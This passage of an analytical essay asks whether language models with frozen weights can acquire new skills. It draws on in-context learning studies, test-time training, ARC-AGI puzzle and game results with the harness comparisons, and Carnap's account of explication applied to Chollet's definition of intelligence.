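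The result mainly removes an easy defense of step 2. If a change in the context and a change in the weights can produce identical answers, someone who says that only the change in weights could be a new skill needs a further reason. They might argue that changes in weights last longer or can alter the system more deeply, but both reasons concern what the system can do after the change.

### Recognizing a task and learning one

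Small networks trained on numerical problems can learn in context, but this doesn't show that LLMs do much of it. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) distinguishes task recognition from task learning. A model that sees three English sentences with Spanish translations will translate a fourth. Three sentences are far too few to learn Spanish from, so this is task recognition: the model recognizes which of its existing abilities the user wants it to use. To test for task learning, researchers change the rules, for example by labeling good film reviews "negative" and bad ones "positive". A model that only recognizes the task will label reviews the usual way, while one that learns from the examples will follow the reversed labels.

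In 2023, a theoretical paper and an experimental one reached somewhat different conclusions. *The Learnability of In-Context Learning* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2023) concluded that in-context learning is more about identifying a task than learning it. But its proof assumes that the training data are a mixture of tasks, which makes that conclusion a natural one to reach. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (Kossen, Gal and Rainforth, 2023) found that LLMs could learn truly novel tasks from examples. However, the models had trouble fully overcoming preferences acquired in training, and they did not weigh all the information in the context equally. *Illusion or Algorithm?* (Niu, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) found that models do more than repeat memorized data, and that what they do resembles an algorithm but has significant limits.

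*Is In-Context Learning Learning?* (de Wynter, 2025) is the most skeptical of the newer studies. De Wynter argues that in-context learning meets the mathematical definition of learning, and that only experiments can show how good it is. He ran a large set of experiments to try to separate it from memorization and the effects of wording. When the prompt contained many examples, the choice of model and the phrasing of the request made little difference. But the models relied on regularities in the prompt, which made them sensitive to changes in the kind of data, and their accuracy varied between formally similar tasks. He concludes that their ability to learn and generalize to unseen tasks is limited. This is good evidence for the weaker argument that frozen models have little intelligence, but even a limited ability to learn new tasks is inconsistent with step 2, which requires that they have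 none.

Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, asked how thoroughly a model has learned a rule that it seems to have inferred. They used ARC puzzles, in which a few pairs of colored grids illustrate a rule and the solver applies it to a new grid. They understand skill acquisition in Chollet's sense, as inference within one task. They reasoned that a person who had grasped a rule could do more than apply it once, so they added five tests for each puzzle:

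- write a program that carries out the rule
- tell correct pairs of grids from incorrect ones
- make up a new pair
- repair a faulty pair
- work backward from an output to a possible input

On 400 public puzzles, five models produced the right grid 63 to 89 percent of the time, but passed all five further tests on only 21 to 58 percent. On 50 puzzles written for the study, they passed all five tests on 1 to 8 percent. Models also often contradicted a rule they had stated correctly.

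These gaps are large, but the measure is strict. A model that passed each test 90 percent of the time, independently of the others, would pass all five only 59 percent of the time. Beger and colleagues also ran the models mostly at low reasoning effort. Their check with people on the new puzzles had only two or three team members produce the output grid for each puzzle, so it doesn't tell us how many of the five tests an ordinary person would pass. Each test began with an empty context, so the model had to infer the rule again. A model that passed one test and failed the next may have learned the rule the first time and missed it the second. The models included GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, and newer models have since replaced them. Still, it seems that a correct answer on a new puzzle often reflects a narrower skill in a model than it would in a person.

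### The case against learning from context

Even a model that learns well in context can learn only what fits in its context window, and it loses what it learned when the session ends. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) calls in-context learning "ephemeral and memoryless", in contrast with continual learning. It also acknowledges that a model whose weights never change is not at risk of catastrophic forgetting.

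Neither limit supports step 2 as it stands. A hotel guest who forgets her room number a week after checking out still learned it. Chollet's formula resets every learner between tasks, so forgetting after a task doesn't lower a system's measured intelligence. A short context window restricts which tasks a system can learn, much as amnesia did for Henry Molaison, but the system can still learn the others. Both limits matter far more for step 4, which is about work.

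A deeper objection, made by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes and others, is that a model cannot build deep new concepts from its context. A strong chess player sees a pinned piece at a glance and can plan with it, while a beginner with a book open has to look up what a pin is and then check the board for one. Training can make a concept part of a network's weights, so that one layer detects it and later layers build on it. No layer has been trained to detect a concept that appears only in the context, so the model has to put it together each time from concepts it already has.

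For one new concept this may not matter much. But each chapter of a mathematics textbook relies on concepts from the chapter before, so a reader who had to reconstruct them all from scratch would have more work with each chapter. A frozen model given a textbook on a field absent from its training might follow the first chapter but be lost by the tenth. A longer context window wouldn't necessarily help. Notes might not help either, because they are only more text for the same weights to interpret.

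Dherin and colleagues' result may not support this objection. The implied change to a layer's weights is of the simplest possible kind and affects the layer's response in only one direction, but it differs from word to word, so the changes together could be much richer than any one of them.

A better reply is that a model can write out its intermediate steps, so it need not do all the reassembly in one pass through its layers. Another is that it can turn a concept into a computer program and use that as a tool, which saves it from working the concept out again. It is unclear how much a model can learn in these ways. Gemini's feat with the grammar book doesn't settle the question, because a model trained on a large part of the internet will have read a great deal about verbs, word order and how grammars describe them. A better test would be to train a model on text with an entire field removed,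 then give it a textbook on that field.

If the objection is right, frozen models can't reach a certain depth of understanding without further training, which would seriously limit the kinds of work they could do. They could still acquire shallower skills, so this objection also fails to establish step 2, which has no exceptions.

### Test-time training

Some systems do change their weights while working on a task. In test-time training, a program copies a trained model, trains the copy briefly on the task's examples and uses it to answer. The program can then discard the copy. In 2024 Chollet told Patel about a version by Jack Cole, who fine-tuned an LLM separately for every ARC puzzle. Chollet said that without this step such a model would score 1 or 2 percent. Patel put Cole's score at 35 percent, with a model of only 240 million weights. Chollet described the technique as adding the active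 inference that LLMs lacked.

Cole's model had also already been trained on millions of generated puzzles of the same kind, but that training wasn't enough by itself. Changing the weights apparently helped this small model in a way that reading the examples did not, which is some of the best evidence that learning from context is the weaker method. The result is less informative about larger models, which may make better use of their context.

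Test-time training also shows that whether weights change and whether learning lasts are separate questions:

| | Gains end with the task | Gains carry over to later tasks |
|---|---|---|
| **Weights stay fixed** | Learning from examples in the context | Notes that the harness brings back |
| **Weights change** | Test-time training | Further training that developers keep |

Patel's complaint that models do not improve over months is about the left-hand column, and step 2 is about the top row. Someone who accepts test-time training as skill acquisition but denies that a frozen model can acquire a skill has to explain why a temporary change in the weights counts when a temporary change in the activations doesn't. The argument about deep concepts might explain this, but it would have to rest on how well each method works, and which works better could vary by model and task.

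### How to account for pretraining

Measuring how efficiently a frozen model learns also requires deciding whether its pretraining, the long first stage of training on a vast body of text, counts as experience or as priors. It is experience if the intelligent system is the training process. If the system is instead the weights and context, pretraining happened before the task began, so whatever it contributed to the solution counts as priors. Chollet's formula counts both experience and priors against the system.

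But pretraining gives a model ways of learning as well as knowledge, and Chollet wants tests to control only for knowledge. People's innate knowledge includes the expectation that objects don't vanish. He calls their innate ways of learning meta-learning priors, and writes that "they *are* intelligence". These include the assumptions that causes come before effects and that big things consist of smaller parts.

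He admits that the line between them is subjective, because knowledge also makes it easier to acquire skills. He mentions the brain's machinery for navigation, which could be seen as knowledge about space or as a specialized way of learning about places.

The formula does not make this distinction. It counts as priors anything in the initial system that shortens the solution, including the functions the system learns with. This works quite well in the shop example. Knowing how to work out prices from bills does not reveal any particular shop's prices, so the learning procedure adds very little to the network's priors. But the network also starts with the assumption that a total is the sum of quantities times prices. That assumption is knowledge, because it is part of every solution, and it also enables the network to learn from so few bills.

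The choice affects the result far more in the case of the grammar book. If everything the model had read about languages in general counts as knowledge, the model started with a great deal of knowledge and added only a little. If some of it counts as a way of learning languages, the same performance shows considerable intelligence. An experienced linguist who learned the language from the same book would present the same problem.

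Knowledge and the ability to learn can't be separated by their origin either, since both depend on pretraining. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025) finds that a model's ability to learn from context depends on the mix of data in its pretraining. Giving more weight to unusual cases helps the model pick out the right task later, especially when conditions have changed, but makes it generalize worse when training data are scarce. When Patel asked why bigger models need fewer examples, Chollet said that they have more reusable building blocks for picking up new patterns. Such a building block is knowledge that makes learning faster, so it belongs to both categories in Chollet's distinction.

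The same difficulty arises with people, as Patel pointed out, because children need years of drills in arithmetic and algebra before they can learn calculus. Chollet agreed that nobody can put together a new solution without building blocks. His practical answer is to test people and machines on tasks that need only the basic knowledge a small child has. This reduces the problem unless someone has trained the machine on millions of similar tasks, as Cole did.

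## What the ARC tests found

Chollet published the first ARC (Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus) test in 2019, together with his definition of intelligence. Nobody can compute his formula for a real system, so the ARC tests are the closest available substitute. ARC Prize has since added two harder versions. On all three, language models scored close to zero at first, and later models, whose weights were still frozen during the test, scored above 95 percent. People disagree about what produced the rise and whether it counts as learning.

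### A puzzle made of colored squares

Beger and colleagues give an example of an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle in which each input is a three-by-three grid with one gray cell in every row. In the output, each row is a single color, with one color for rows whose gray cell was on the left, another for the middle, and a third for the right. The solver has to work out the rule from a few input-output pairs and apply it to a new input.

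Every puzzle has a different rule but the same format. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes grids of up to 30 by 30 cells in ten colors, usually with three example pairs and two attempts at each answer. The puzzles require only what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the idea that objects hold together, the difference between inside and outside, and arithmetic with small whole numbers. Children usually have this knowledge before age four. No language or facts about the world are needed. Two people who tried the original private set scored 97 and 98 percent, and between them they solved every puzzle.

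The design follows the formula. If all test takers start with the same core knowledge and see the same few examples, their priors and experience are equal, so differences in their scores should reflect how well they turn that knowledge and those examples into a new skill. This works for comparing people, but it works for a language model only if its training gave it no further help with the puzzles.

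Whether such a puzzle requires generalization in the formula's strict sense depends on how broadly the task is defined. If the task is the single puzzle with gray cells, the shortest program that gets the examples right is almost certainly the intended rule, so the generalization difficulty is close to zero. CompressARC, a tiny network by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, is evidence that this holds for many puzzles. It starts with random weights, trains only on the puzzle it is solving, and searches for a short description of that puzzle. It solves 20 percent of an ARC-AGI-1 evaluation set, and for those puzzles a simple fit to the examples was evidently enough. If the task is the whole test, the difficulty is high, because a program that stored the rules of all the public puzzles would fail on a new one. The broader definition seems closer to the test's purpose, since the test never repeats a rule.

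### From program search to o3

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's paper introducing the third test, also recounts the history of the first. The winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20 percent of the private puzzles with a program that tried out combinations of hand-written operations. Language models did worse. By ARC Prize's account, GPT-3 scored 0 percent in 2020, and GPT-4o reached only 5 percent by 2024, even though models and their training data had grown enormously. ARC Prize argues that the models scored poorly because they could retrieve and blend patterns from their training but could not handle a puzzle unlike anything in it.

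In the 2024 competition, test-time training raised the best score on the private puzzles to 53.5 percent. In December 2024, ARC Prize announced that OpenAI's o3 had scored 75.7 percent on another hidden set, and 87.5 percent with roughly 172 times as much compute.

The weights of o3 stayed fixed during the test, as GPT-4o's did. Chollet still counted o3 as adapting, though earlier that year he had complained that LLMs mostly do static inference. The difference was the chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering. Chollet and colleagues interpret this text as a program written in ordinary language. A reasoning model drafts a rule, checks it against the examples, finds a mismatch and revises it. They call this a refinement loop and put it in the same family as test-time training, where the loop revises the weights instead of the text.

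Such a text can be very long. On one ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 Pro used 96 tokens of reasoning (a token is a word or part of one), while Gemini 3 Deep Think, a version that reasons for longer, used 138,000. In Chollet's formalism, the growing text is part of the system's state, and its final version of the rule can serve as the skill program. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper says that reasoning at test time gave LLM-based systems their first "non-zero fluid intelligence". So the organization Chollet co-founded does not accept step 2 of the argument, at least if the step is about weights.

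The jump from GPT-4o to o3 is not clean evidence for this view, because o3 was also trained differently. Beger and colleagues cite a report that its training data included public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. The second test, ARC-AGI-2, provides a comparison with the weights held constant. Gemini 3 Pro scored 31 percent by itself and 54 percent with a harness, written by the company Poetiq, that has a model propose and improve its answers over many rounds. The harness raised the cost per puzzle from $0.81 to $31. But Poetiq's engineers built it for this kind of puzzle, so part of the gain may come from their work.

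### The second set of puzzles

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has the same format but harder rules. A rule may take several steps or require the solver to work out what a shape stands for. People need about five minutes per puzzle, compared with half a minute on the first test. ARC Prize kept only puzzles that at least two members of the public had solved.

Verified scores rose quickly:

- 3.0 percent for o3 in May 2025
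- 24 percent for the winner of the 2025 competition, a small model that used test-time training and a great deal of artificial practice data
- 37.6 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 in December 2025, which ARC Prize then listed as the best commercial model
- 92.5 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026

By November 2026 the best score in ARC Prize's *Results*, its table of verified scores, was 95.8 percent, for GPT-6.2.

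Each of these scores comes from a different model with different training. The rise could therefore have come from developers making models that learn better from a few examples, or models that already knew more about puzzles of this kind. Either would raise the score, but only better learning would raise a model's intelligence as Chollet defines it.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colors and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing moves until the player acts. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win, so the player must find out by trying things. Each game has several levels. The first is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the player learned on earlier ones.

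ARC Prize published 25 of the games and kept 110 hidden, half of them for testing commercial models. It made the hidden games harder than the public ones and deliberately different from them. It also simulated random play to check that a player could hardly ever succeed by luck.

The score depends on how many actions a player needs. For each level, it compares an AI with the median person among those who completed the level:

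$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

Here h is the person's number of actions and a is the AI's. If the person took 20 actions and the AI took 40, the ratio is a half and the AI gets 25 percent for the level. Squaring the ratio increases the penalty for wasted actions. ARC Prize stops an AI that has used five times the human number, when completing the level would earn it only 4 percent.

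An AI that beats the human baseline gets extra credit, with the ratio capped at 1.15. According to the paper's text, an AI can score at most 115 percent on a level, but the formula squares the capped ratio, which allows about 132 percent. Later levels count for more, and in a five-level game the last is worth five times as much as the first. A whole game can't score above 100 percent, and an AI that doesn't finish it gets at most the share of points for the levels it completed.

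Because of the extra credit, an AI can score 100 percent without matching human efficiency on every level. In a five-level game, an AI that earned the maximum on the last level could use about 9 percent more actions than the human baseline on each of the others and still score 100 percent. But the human baseline is demanding, because it leaves out everyone who got stuck on the level. When ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100 percent of the games, it means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. OpenAI estimated from ARC Prize's records that the average tester scored 48 percent on the public games.

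The number of actions is a fairly good stand-in for experience in Chollet's formula, because a player gets new information by acting. The two differ when an action gives the player no new information. For example, a tenth press of a key that does nothing adds no experience under the formula, but it lowers the ARC-AGI-3 score.

### The same weights with a better memory

When ARC Prize released the games, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5 percent. GPT-5.6 Sol later scored 7.8 percent. The low score puzzled researchers at OpenAI, because the same model had finished the video game *Pokémon FireRed* and solved open problems in mathematics. They looked at how it was playing and published their findings in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

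They found two causes in ARC Prize's harness. First, it discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans and guesses behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Second, the harness dropped the oldest part of the record once it exceeded 175,000 characters.

OpenAI changed both settings. Its own harness kept the model's reasoning and had the history summarized when the context grew too long, a step called compaction. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and it produced a sixth as much text. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level under the official harness, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels with the new settings.

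OpenAI has an interest in a higher score, and the public games are easier than the hidden ones, but ARC Prize found the same pattern with its hidden games in September 2026. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two sets of runs with one model. In the "Standard" harness, the model carried forward only the notes it chose to write. In the "Provider Adapter" harness, the system also preserved the model's hidden reasoning state and compacted long histories. ARC Prize repeated both at several effort settings, which control how much the model reasons before it acts.

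| Reasoning effort | Standard (own notes only) | Provider Adapter (reasoning preserved) |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With its reasoning preserved and effort set to maximum, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. This contradicted ARC Prize's forecast that people would still use actions more efficiently than machines even after machines could finish the games.

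The scores in the Provider Adapter column are nearly the same, so once the harness kept the model's state, thinking harder before each move made almost no difference. In the bottom row, the model was set to no reasoning and should have had little hidden reasoning to preserve, yet its score rose from 35.2 to 96.7 percent. Compacting old context, or some other difference in how the harness keeps the record, may therefore matter as much as preserving the reasoning. In its own experiment, OpenAI found that adding compaction after restoring the reasoning raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score further, but it gives no separate figures for the two changes.

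### Where the learning happened

If the weights and context together are the learner, one way to test it is to measure how well a model plays with and without its record. These experiments come close to that test. The weights were the same in both conditions, and the second harness added no information about the games. The harness only kept more of what the model had already seen and worked out. Since the scores changed so much, a large part of what the model used to win must have been in its context.

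For example, one game has mechanisms that the player can lengthen and shorten. Nobody had told Astra that they existed, but in its notes it invented a shorthand for the length of each one, the position of the controls and the order of its next moves. One plan read, in effect, "extend this one to three, retract that one to two, then shorten the first to one".

Some of the gain from the harness probably came from restoring the model's memory for plans rather than from learning. A person who forgot their plan after every move would also play badly. But in a game without instructions, players can't plan until they have some idea of what the controls do and what counts as winning. If that information wasn't in the weights, the model got it by playing.

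The games also require generalization in the formula's sense, which the experiment with hidden prices did not. They are deterministic (the same moves always have the same effect), so the shortest program that wins the first level may be a fixed list of moves, which is useless on the second level. A player has to take something more general from the earlier levels to win the later ones in about as many actions as a person. Astra did this with frozen weights. Step 2 allows no exceptions, so this result refutes it unless Astra's training had already taught it these games or very similar ones.

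### Which harness is fair

ARC Prize introduced its bare interface because a harness can contain the intelligence of the people who wrote it. In an early trial, researchers designed harnesses around three of the public games and then tried them on the others. With one such harness, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0.0 to 97.1 percent on a variant of one game, while on another it scored 0.0 percent with and without the harness. To demonstrate the problem, ARC Prize released a harness that scores 100 percent on every public game by replaying the moves of human players. Strands Agents, which makes such software, reports 99.95 percent for Claude Opus 5 in its own harness, against an official 30.16 percent. The higher score means little unless the games were hidden and the harness was not designed around them.

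ARC Prize also defends its Standard harness because it treats every company's model alike and supplies all the information a player needs, leaving the model to decide what to write down. ARC Prize thinks a future general AI should be able to win under those conditions. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* makes a similar argument, criticizing OpenAI for announcing an era of general AI based on the 99.9 percent score.

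OpenAI replies that its two settings are not specific to ARC. It trains its models to reason privately and to keep that reasoning as part of the conversation, and it runs them this way in ChatGPT and in Codex, its programming tool. On this view, a harness that discards the reasoning tests the model under conditions it was not made for and few customers would choose.

A shared interface is better for ranking models from different companies, but the Provider Adapter is more informative about whether a frozen model can acquire a skill, since nobody would measure how well a person learns a game by erasing their thoughts between moves. The worry about adding human intelligence to the system hardly applies to the adapter, because saving a model's own reasoning adds no information about the game. ARC Prize now reports the two conditions separately. Even the 62.7 percent that Astra scored with only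 its own notes is far too high for a system that learned nothing while it played.

Astra went further in a third setup, where it had a tool for running code and wrote software for each game as it played. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a program for finding routes, then added one for combat, one for predicting the patrols, and one for checking its predictions against what happened. This is a case of a model turning new concepts into programs, which is one reply to the objection that models can't build such concepts on top of one another from context alone. ARC Prize cautions that these results reflect the model and its tools together, and that its human testers didn't even have a notepad.

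### Scores since September 2026

GPT-6.2 reached 100 percent on the games in November 2026. A selection from ARC Prize's table shows how unevenly models have progressed:

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 (OpenAI) | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100.00% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.09% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.72% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 (DeepSeek) | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.81% |
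| Inkling 2 Small (Thinking Machines) | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.55% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (Anthropic) | 89.0% | 61.3% | 2.82% |

Inkling 2 Small solves more than 80 percent of the harder puzzles but scores under 3 percent on the games. This gap would be surprising if the puzzles and the games measured one general ability to learn. A possible explanation is that a developer can train for the puzzle format without making the model a much better learner. ARC Prize may also have run these models with different harnesses, which can make a large difference, as it did for Astra.

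### Training on similar material

Chollet's formula counts prior knowledge against a system, but no ARC test measures how much prior knowledge a model has. Instead, each scored task is new and kept secret, which is meant to make that knowledge useless.

Chollet and colleagues think this stopped working for the first two tests. ARC Prize tested Gemini 3 Deep Think with a prompt that presented the grids as plain numbers and mentioned neither ARC nor colors. In its reasoning, the model called 3 green and 6 magenta, which matches ARC's color code, so it had evidently seen a lot of ARC material. A developer can also have a model invent new puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning. After millions of rounds, a new private puzzle will probably resemble something the model has practiced. Chollet and colleagues believe something like this has happened, by accident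 or on purpose, but they can't say how much it raised the scores.

Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a network with 75 million weights that its developers trained from scratch on ARC puzzles and altered copies of them, with no ordinary text. By the company's own figures, the network solved about 76 percent of a public ARC-AGI-1 set after about four hours on a single chip, but only about 17 percent of ARC-AGI-2. So a narrow system with enough of the right practice can score high on ARC-AGI-1 without broad knowledge or anything like general intelligence.

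*ARC Prize 2025* concludes more broadly that reasoning models depend on "knowledge coverage". They do reliably well at a kind of task if their training covered the relevant knowledge and if something can check their answers, as in mathematics and programming. Elsewhere they do much worse. Chollet and colleagues write that people's ability to reason is not bound to knowledge in the same way. This contrast seems overdrawn, because people also reason badly about subjects they know nothing about. A difference of degree is more plausible. If models depend on prior knowledge much more than people do, their scores overstate their intelligence in Chollet's sense even when nobody has cheated.

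ARC-AGI-3 is better protected, since few of its games are public and the hidden ones differ from them by design. But a developer could still train a model on thousands of invented games in the same style. ARC Prize considers this a form of overfitting and wants to discount it, but it can't inspect companies' training data. Opus 4.6 scored 0.5 percent and Astra scored 99.9 percent six months later, which was enough time for both better general methods and a lot of targeted practice. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol's score tripled when a different harness allowed it to keep its reasoning. Practice alone can't explain that increase, because any practice was already in the model's weights under both harnesses.

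### Whether a right answer means that the model has the rule

Prior knowledge makes a score hard to interpret, and a model can also answer correctly without working out the full rule. In Beger and colleagues' PotARCin study, models often produced the right grid for a puzzle but then failed at least one of five further tests of the same rule.

The models passed all five tests 7 to 19 percentage points more often than they would have if success on each test were independent of success on the others, so they understood the rules better than the totals alone suggest. The further tests also changed the models' ranking. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 were about equal at producing the right grid, which is all that ordinary ARC scores measure, but Gemini passed all five further tests on 20.6 percentage points more of the puzzles.

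The most telling result is that a model could write a program for the right rule and still fail to follow that rule in another answer. One of the tests asks for a program that carries out the rule, so Beger and colleagues could compare a model's other answers with its own program. When the program was right and another answer was wrong, the two agreed only 21 percent of the time. If the model had simply misunderstood the puzzle, its program would have been wrong too.

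Success was also unstable. GPT-5.4 passed all five tests on 185 of the 400 puzzles in one run and on 188 in another, but only 146 puzzles were the same in both runs. The researchers then took 20 puzzles on which it had passed every test and tested it ten more times on each, with fresh examples. It failed at least once on 15 of them.

These findings may partly reflect forgetting, because each test began with an empty context. Giving a model all five tests in one conversation would be a useful check. If the contradictions disappeared, the model would have acquired the rule and then lost it with the context. If they remained, a model's ordinary ARC score would reflect a shallower skill than a person who solved the same puzzles would usually have. Newer models' scores on ordinary ARC puzzles don't show whether the gap has closed.

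### Cost, length and memory

ARC-AGI-3 counts only actions in the game. A model may write a hundred thousand words of reasoning before it presses a key, and none of that reasoning is counted. Astra's run at 99.9 percent cost $18,817 for the 55 games, or about $340 a game. ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 for each game they attempted and another $5 if they finished it. Chollet's formula also leaves out computing, so the omission isn't a flaw by that standard, but an employer choosing between a person and a machine would care about it. In this case preserving the model's state also made it cheaper to run, since the Provider Adapter cost less than the Standard harness at every level of effort.

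A person can finish one of the games in about 20 minutes, every game has a definite goal, and the rules never change in the middle of a level for reasons outside the game. ARC Prize acknowledges that the real world is not like this. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports complaints from users of the first model to get a perfect score. They said that on long jobs it stopped to ask strange questions and repeated the same steps in a loop. These complaints are anecdotal, but the model also scored no higher than its predecessor on an independent index of programming ability.

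Finally, none of the three tests rewards learning that carries over from one task to the next. In the Standard harness, a model's notes last for one game. ARC Prize also chose games that have as little as possible in common. As a practical check, its designers considered two games too similar if a single program could win both and still be less than half as long as two separate programs put together. This check is a rough version of the relative complexity in Chollet's formula, and it means that a player with an excellent memory for earlier games would gain little from it. The human testers did play about nine games in a session, so they may have picked up some general habits, such as trying every key first. A model that starts each game with an empty context can't do this. Letting it keep its notes from one game to the next would be an easy way to find out how much difference this makes.

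## Whether the definition begs the question

GPT-6 Astra learned to win unfamiliar games while its weights stayed fixed. Someone could accept this and still deny that Astra is intelligent, by defining intelligence to exclude every model with frozen weights. Whether we would learn anything about Astra from that depends on the kind of definition.

### Kinds of definition

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) calls a definition descriptive if it aims to fit the way people already use a word. A case that doesn't fit counts against it. For example, if a philosopher defines knowledge as true belief, one can object that a gambler who felt sure of the winning number and happened to be right did not know it.

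A stipulative definition makes no claim about existing use. For example, the encyclopedia introduces the word "raimex" for a rational, imaginative, experiencing being. The definition makes it certain that all raimexes are rational, but you still have to observe your neighbor to find out whether they are one.

Explication, a method the philosopher Rudolf Carnap described in the 1940s, lies between the two. It replaces a vague concept with a more exact one, keeping the uses that matter for some purpose and changing others if that helps. Carnap's example is the everyday concept of a fish, which once included whales. Brun (2015) remarks in *Explication as a Method of Conceptual Re-engineering* that this concept is perfectly good for fishmongers. Biologists replaced it with one that excludes whales because the new grouping suited their theories better.

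Carnap had four criteria for a good explication:

- **Similarity.** People can use the new concept in place of the old one where it matters, though the two may differ a good deal elsewhere.
- **Exactness.** The new concept is more precise than the old one.
- **Fruitfulness.** The new concept helps people to state general laws and connects with theories that already work.
- **Simplicity.** If several candidates do well on the other criteria, the simplest is best.

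Each criterion is a matter of degree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology*, a supplement to its entry on Carnap, adds that a word has no single correct explication. Two explications of the same word can coexist for different purposes.

In 1938 the philosopher Charles Stevenson described a more suspect way to change a word's meaning, which he called persuasive definition. Some familiar words express approval or disapproval as well as describing something. In a passage quoted in ICAR's *Definition (4): Persuasive Definition*, he says that a persuasive definition changes what such a word describes but keeps its emotional force, in order to redirect people's attitudes. A politician who says that true freedom is obedience to the law hopes that listeners will transfer their approval of freedom to obedience. Stevenson accepted that this can be done legitimately, as Aberdein (1998)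 points out in *Persuasive Definition*, so calling a definition persuasive does not refute it.

### What kind of definition Chollet gives

Chollet's definition of intelligence is best understood as an explication, and we can judge it by Carnap's criteria. He isn't reporting how people use the word. He says that dictionary definitions help to make sure people are discussing the same thing but give researchers nothing to measure, and he wants a "useful North Star" for research. He grants that many definitions may be valid in different contexts and that his is not the "one true" definition, and he doesn't expect broad agreement on it. But he isn't simply stipulating a meaning either, because he defends his choice with examples, such as chess machines, that people already have opinions about.

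Chollet's definition does fairly well on exactness. Carnap asks only that the new concept be more precise than the old one, and Chollet specifies what counts for and against a system. But the formula is less exact than it looks, because someone has to choose the programming language, the threshold and the list of valued tasks that the score depends on.

Similarity is harder to judge. The definition matches most people's judgments about Deep Blue and about Block's machine that looks up its side of a conversation, but not about a being that starts with every human skill. Carnap would not count this as a refutation, just as he did not object to biologists no longer classing whales as fish. But the biologists gained something by reclassifying whales, so we should ask what AI researchers gain by calling a being with every human skill unintelligent.

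Whether the definition begs the question depends on how fruitful it is. It has been a useful guide to research, because it led to the ARC tests, which revealed a weakness that making models larger did not fix. However, Carnap also wanted new concepts to support general laws. One of his examples is temperature, which replaced the vague idea of warmth with a number and let physicists state how gases expand. Nobody has found comparable laws about skill-acquisition efficiency. A good score on one ARC test doesn't even reliably predict a good score on another, as Inkling 2 Small showed. By this standard the psychologists' *g* is more fruitful, at least for people, because it relates their scores on different tests.

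Simplicity matters least. Chollet defines intelligence in a simple sentence, but his formula for it is complicated. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* shortens the definition to how quickly you can learn new skills. This leaves out priors and generalization difficulty, without which Chollet's idea differs little from speed of learning.

The definition is therefore a respectable explication for Chollet's purpose, but it may not suit others. The philosopher Peter Strawson objected to Carnap that replacing a concept changes the subject instead of solving the philosophical problem. Carnap replied that many such problems come from the vagueness of ordinary words and disappear once someone makes the words precise. A researcher who asks whether models are intelligent in order to decide what to work on may lose nothing by the replacement. But a translator who wants to know whether a model could take over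 her job is asking a different question, and she can't answer it with this definition.

### Trading on the word

"Intelligent" is a term of praise. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* compares it with the philosopher W. B. Gallie's "essentially contested concepts", which people never stop arguing about how to apply because they express an appraisal as well as a description. This makes Chollet's definition easy to use persuasively, even if he did not intend it. People who hear that a frozen model has low skill-acquisition efficiency will naturally ask how low and on which tasks, but if they hear that it is not intelligent, they may take this to mean that it is stupid and can be ignored. A good precaution is to replace "intelligent" with its definition and check whether the conclusion still seems to follow.

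Chollet's disclaimer protects his paper against much of this criticism. ARC Prize is less careful. It accepts that a system able to automate most economically valuable work is a useful goal, but calls this definition of AGI "an incorrect measure of intelligence". If there is no one true definition, a rival definition can be unsuited to a purpose but can hardly be incorrect. ARC Prize also describes its own benchmark as the only one that measures progress towards general intelligence, which is at best true under its own definition. ARC Prize has an interest in which definition is accepted, but so does OpenAI, whose charter defines AGI by economically valuable work and which sells systems to do such work.

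### When the argument is circular

Step 1 equates intelligence with efficiency at acquiring new skills. As Chollet meant it, this does not beg the question, because the case for it rests on examples like Deep Blue rather than on language models. The problem is that "acquiring a skill" can mean several things.

| "Acquiring a skill" means | Step 1: intelligence is efficiency at this | Step 2: a frozen model never does this | Result |
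|---|---|---|---|
| Changing one's weights | Chollet gives no reason to believe it | True by definition | Circular |
| Improving at a new task by any means | Chollet's definition | An empirical claim, and the ARC-AGI-3 results count against it | Not circular, but step 2 is probably false |
| Improving at a new task and keeping the improvement afterwards | Stricter than Chollet's definition | True of a model that keeps no notes, uncertain for one that does | Not circular, but step 1 needs a new argument |

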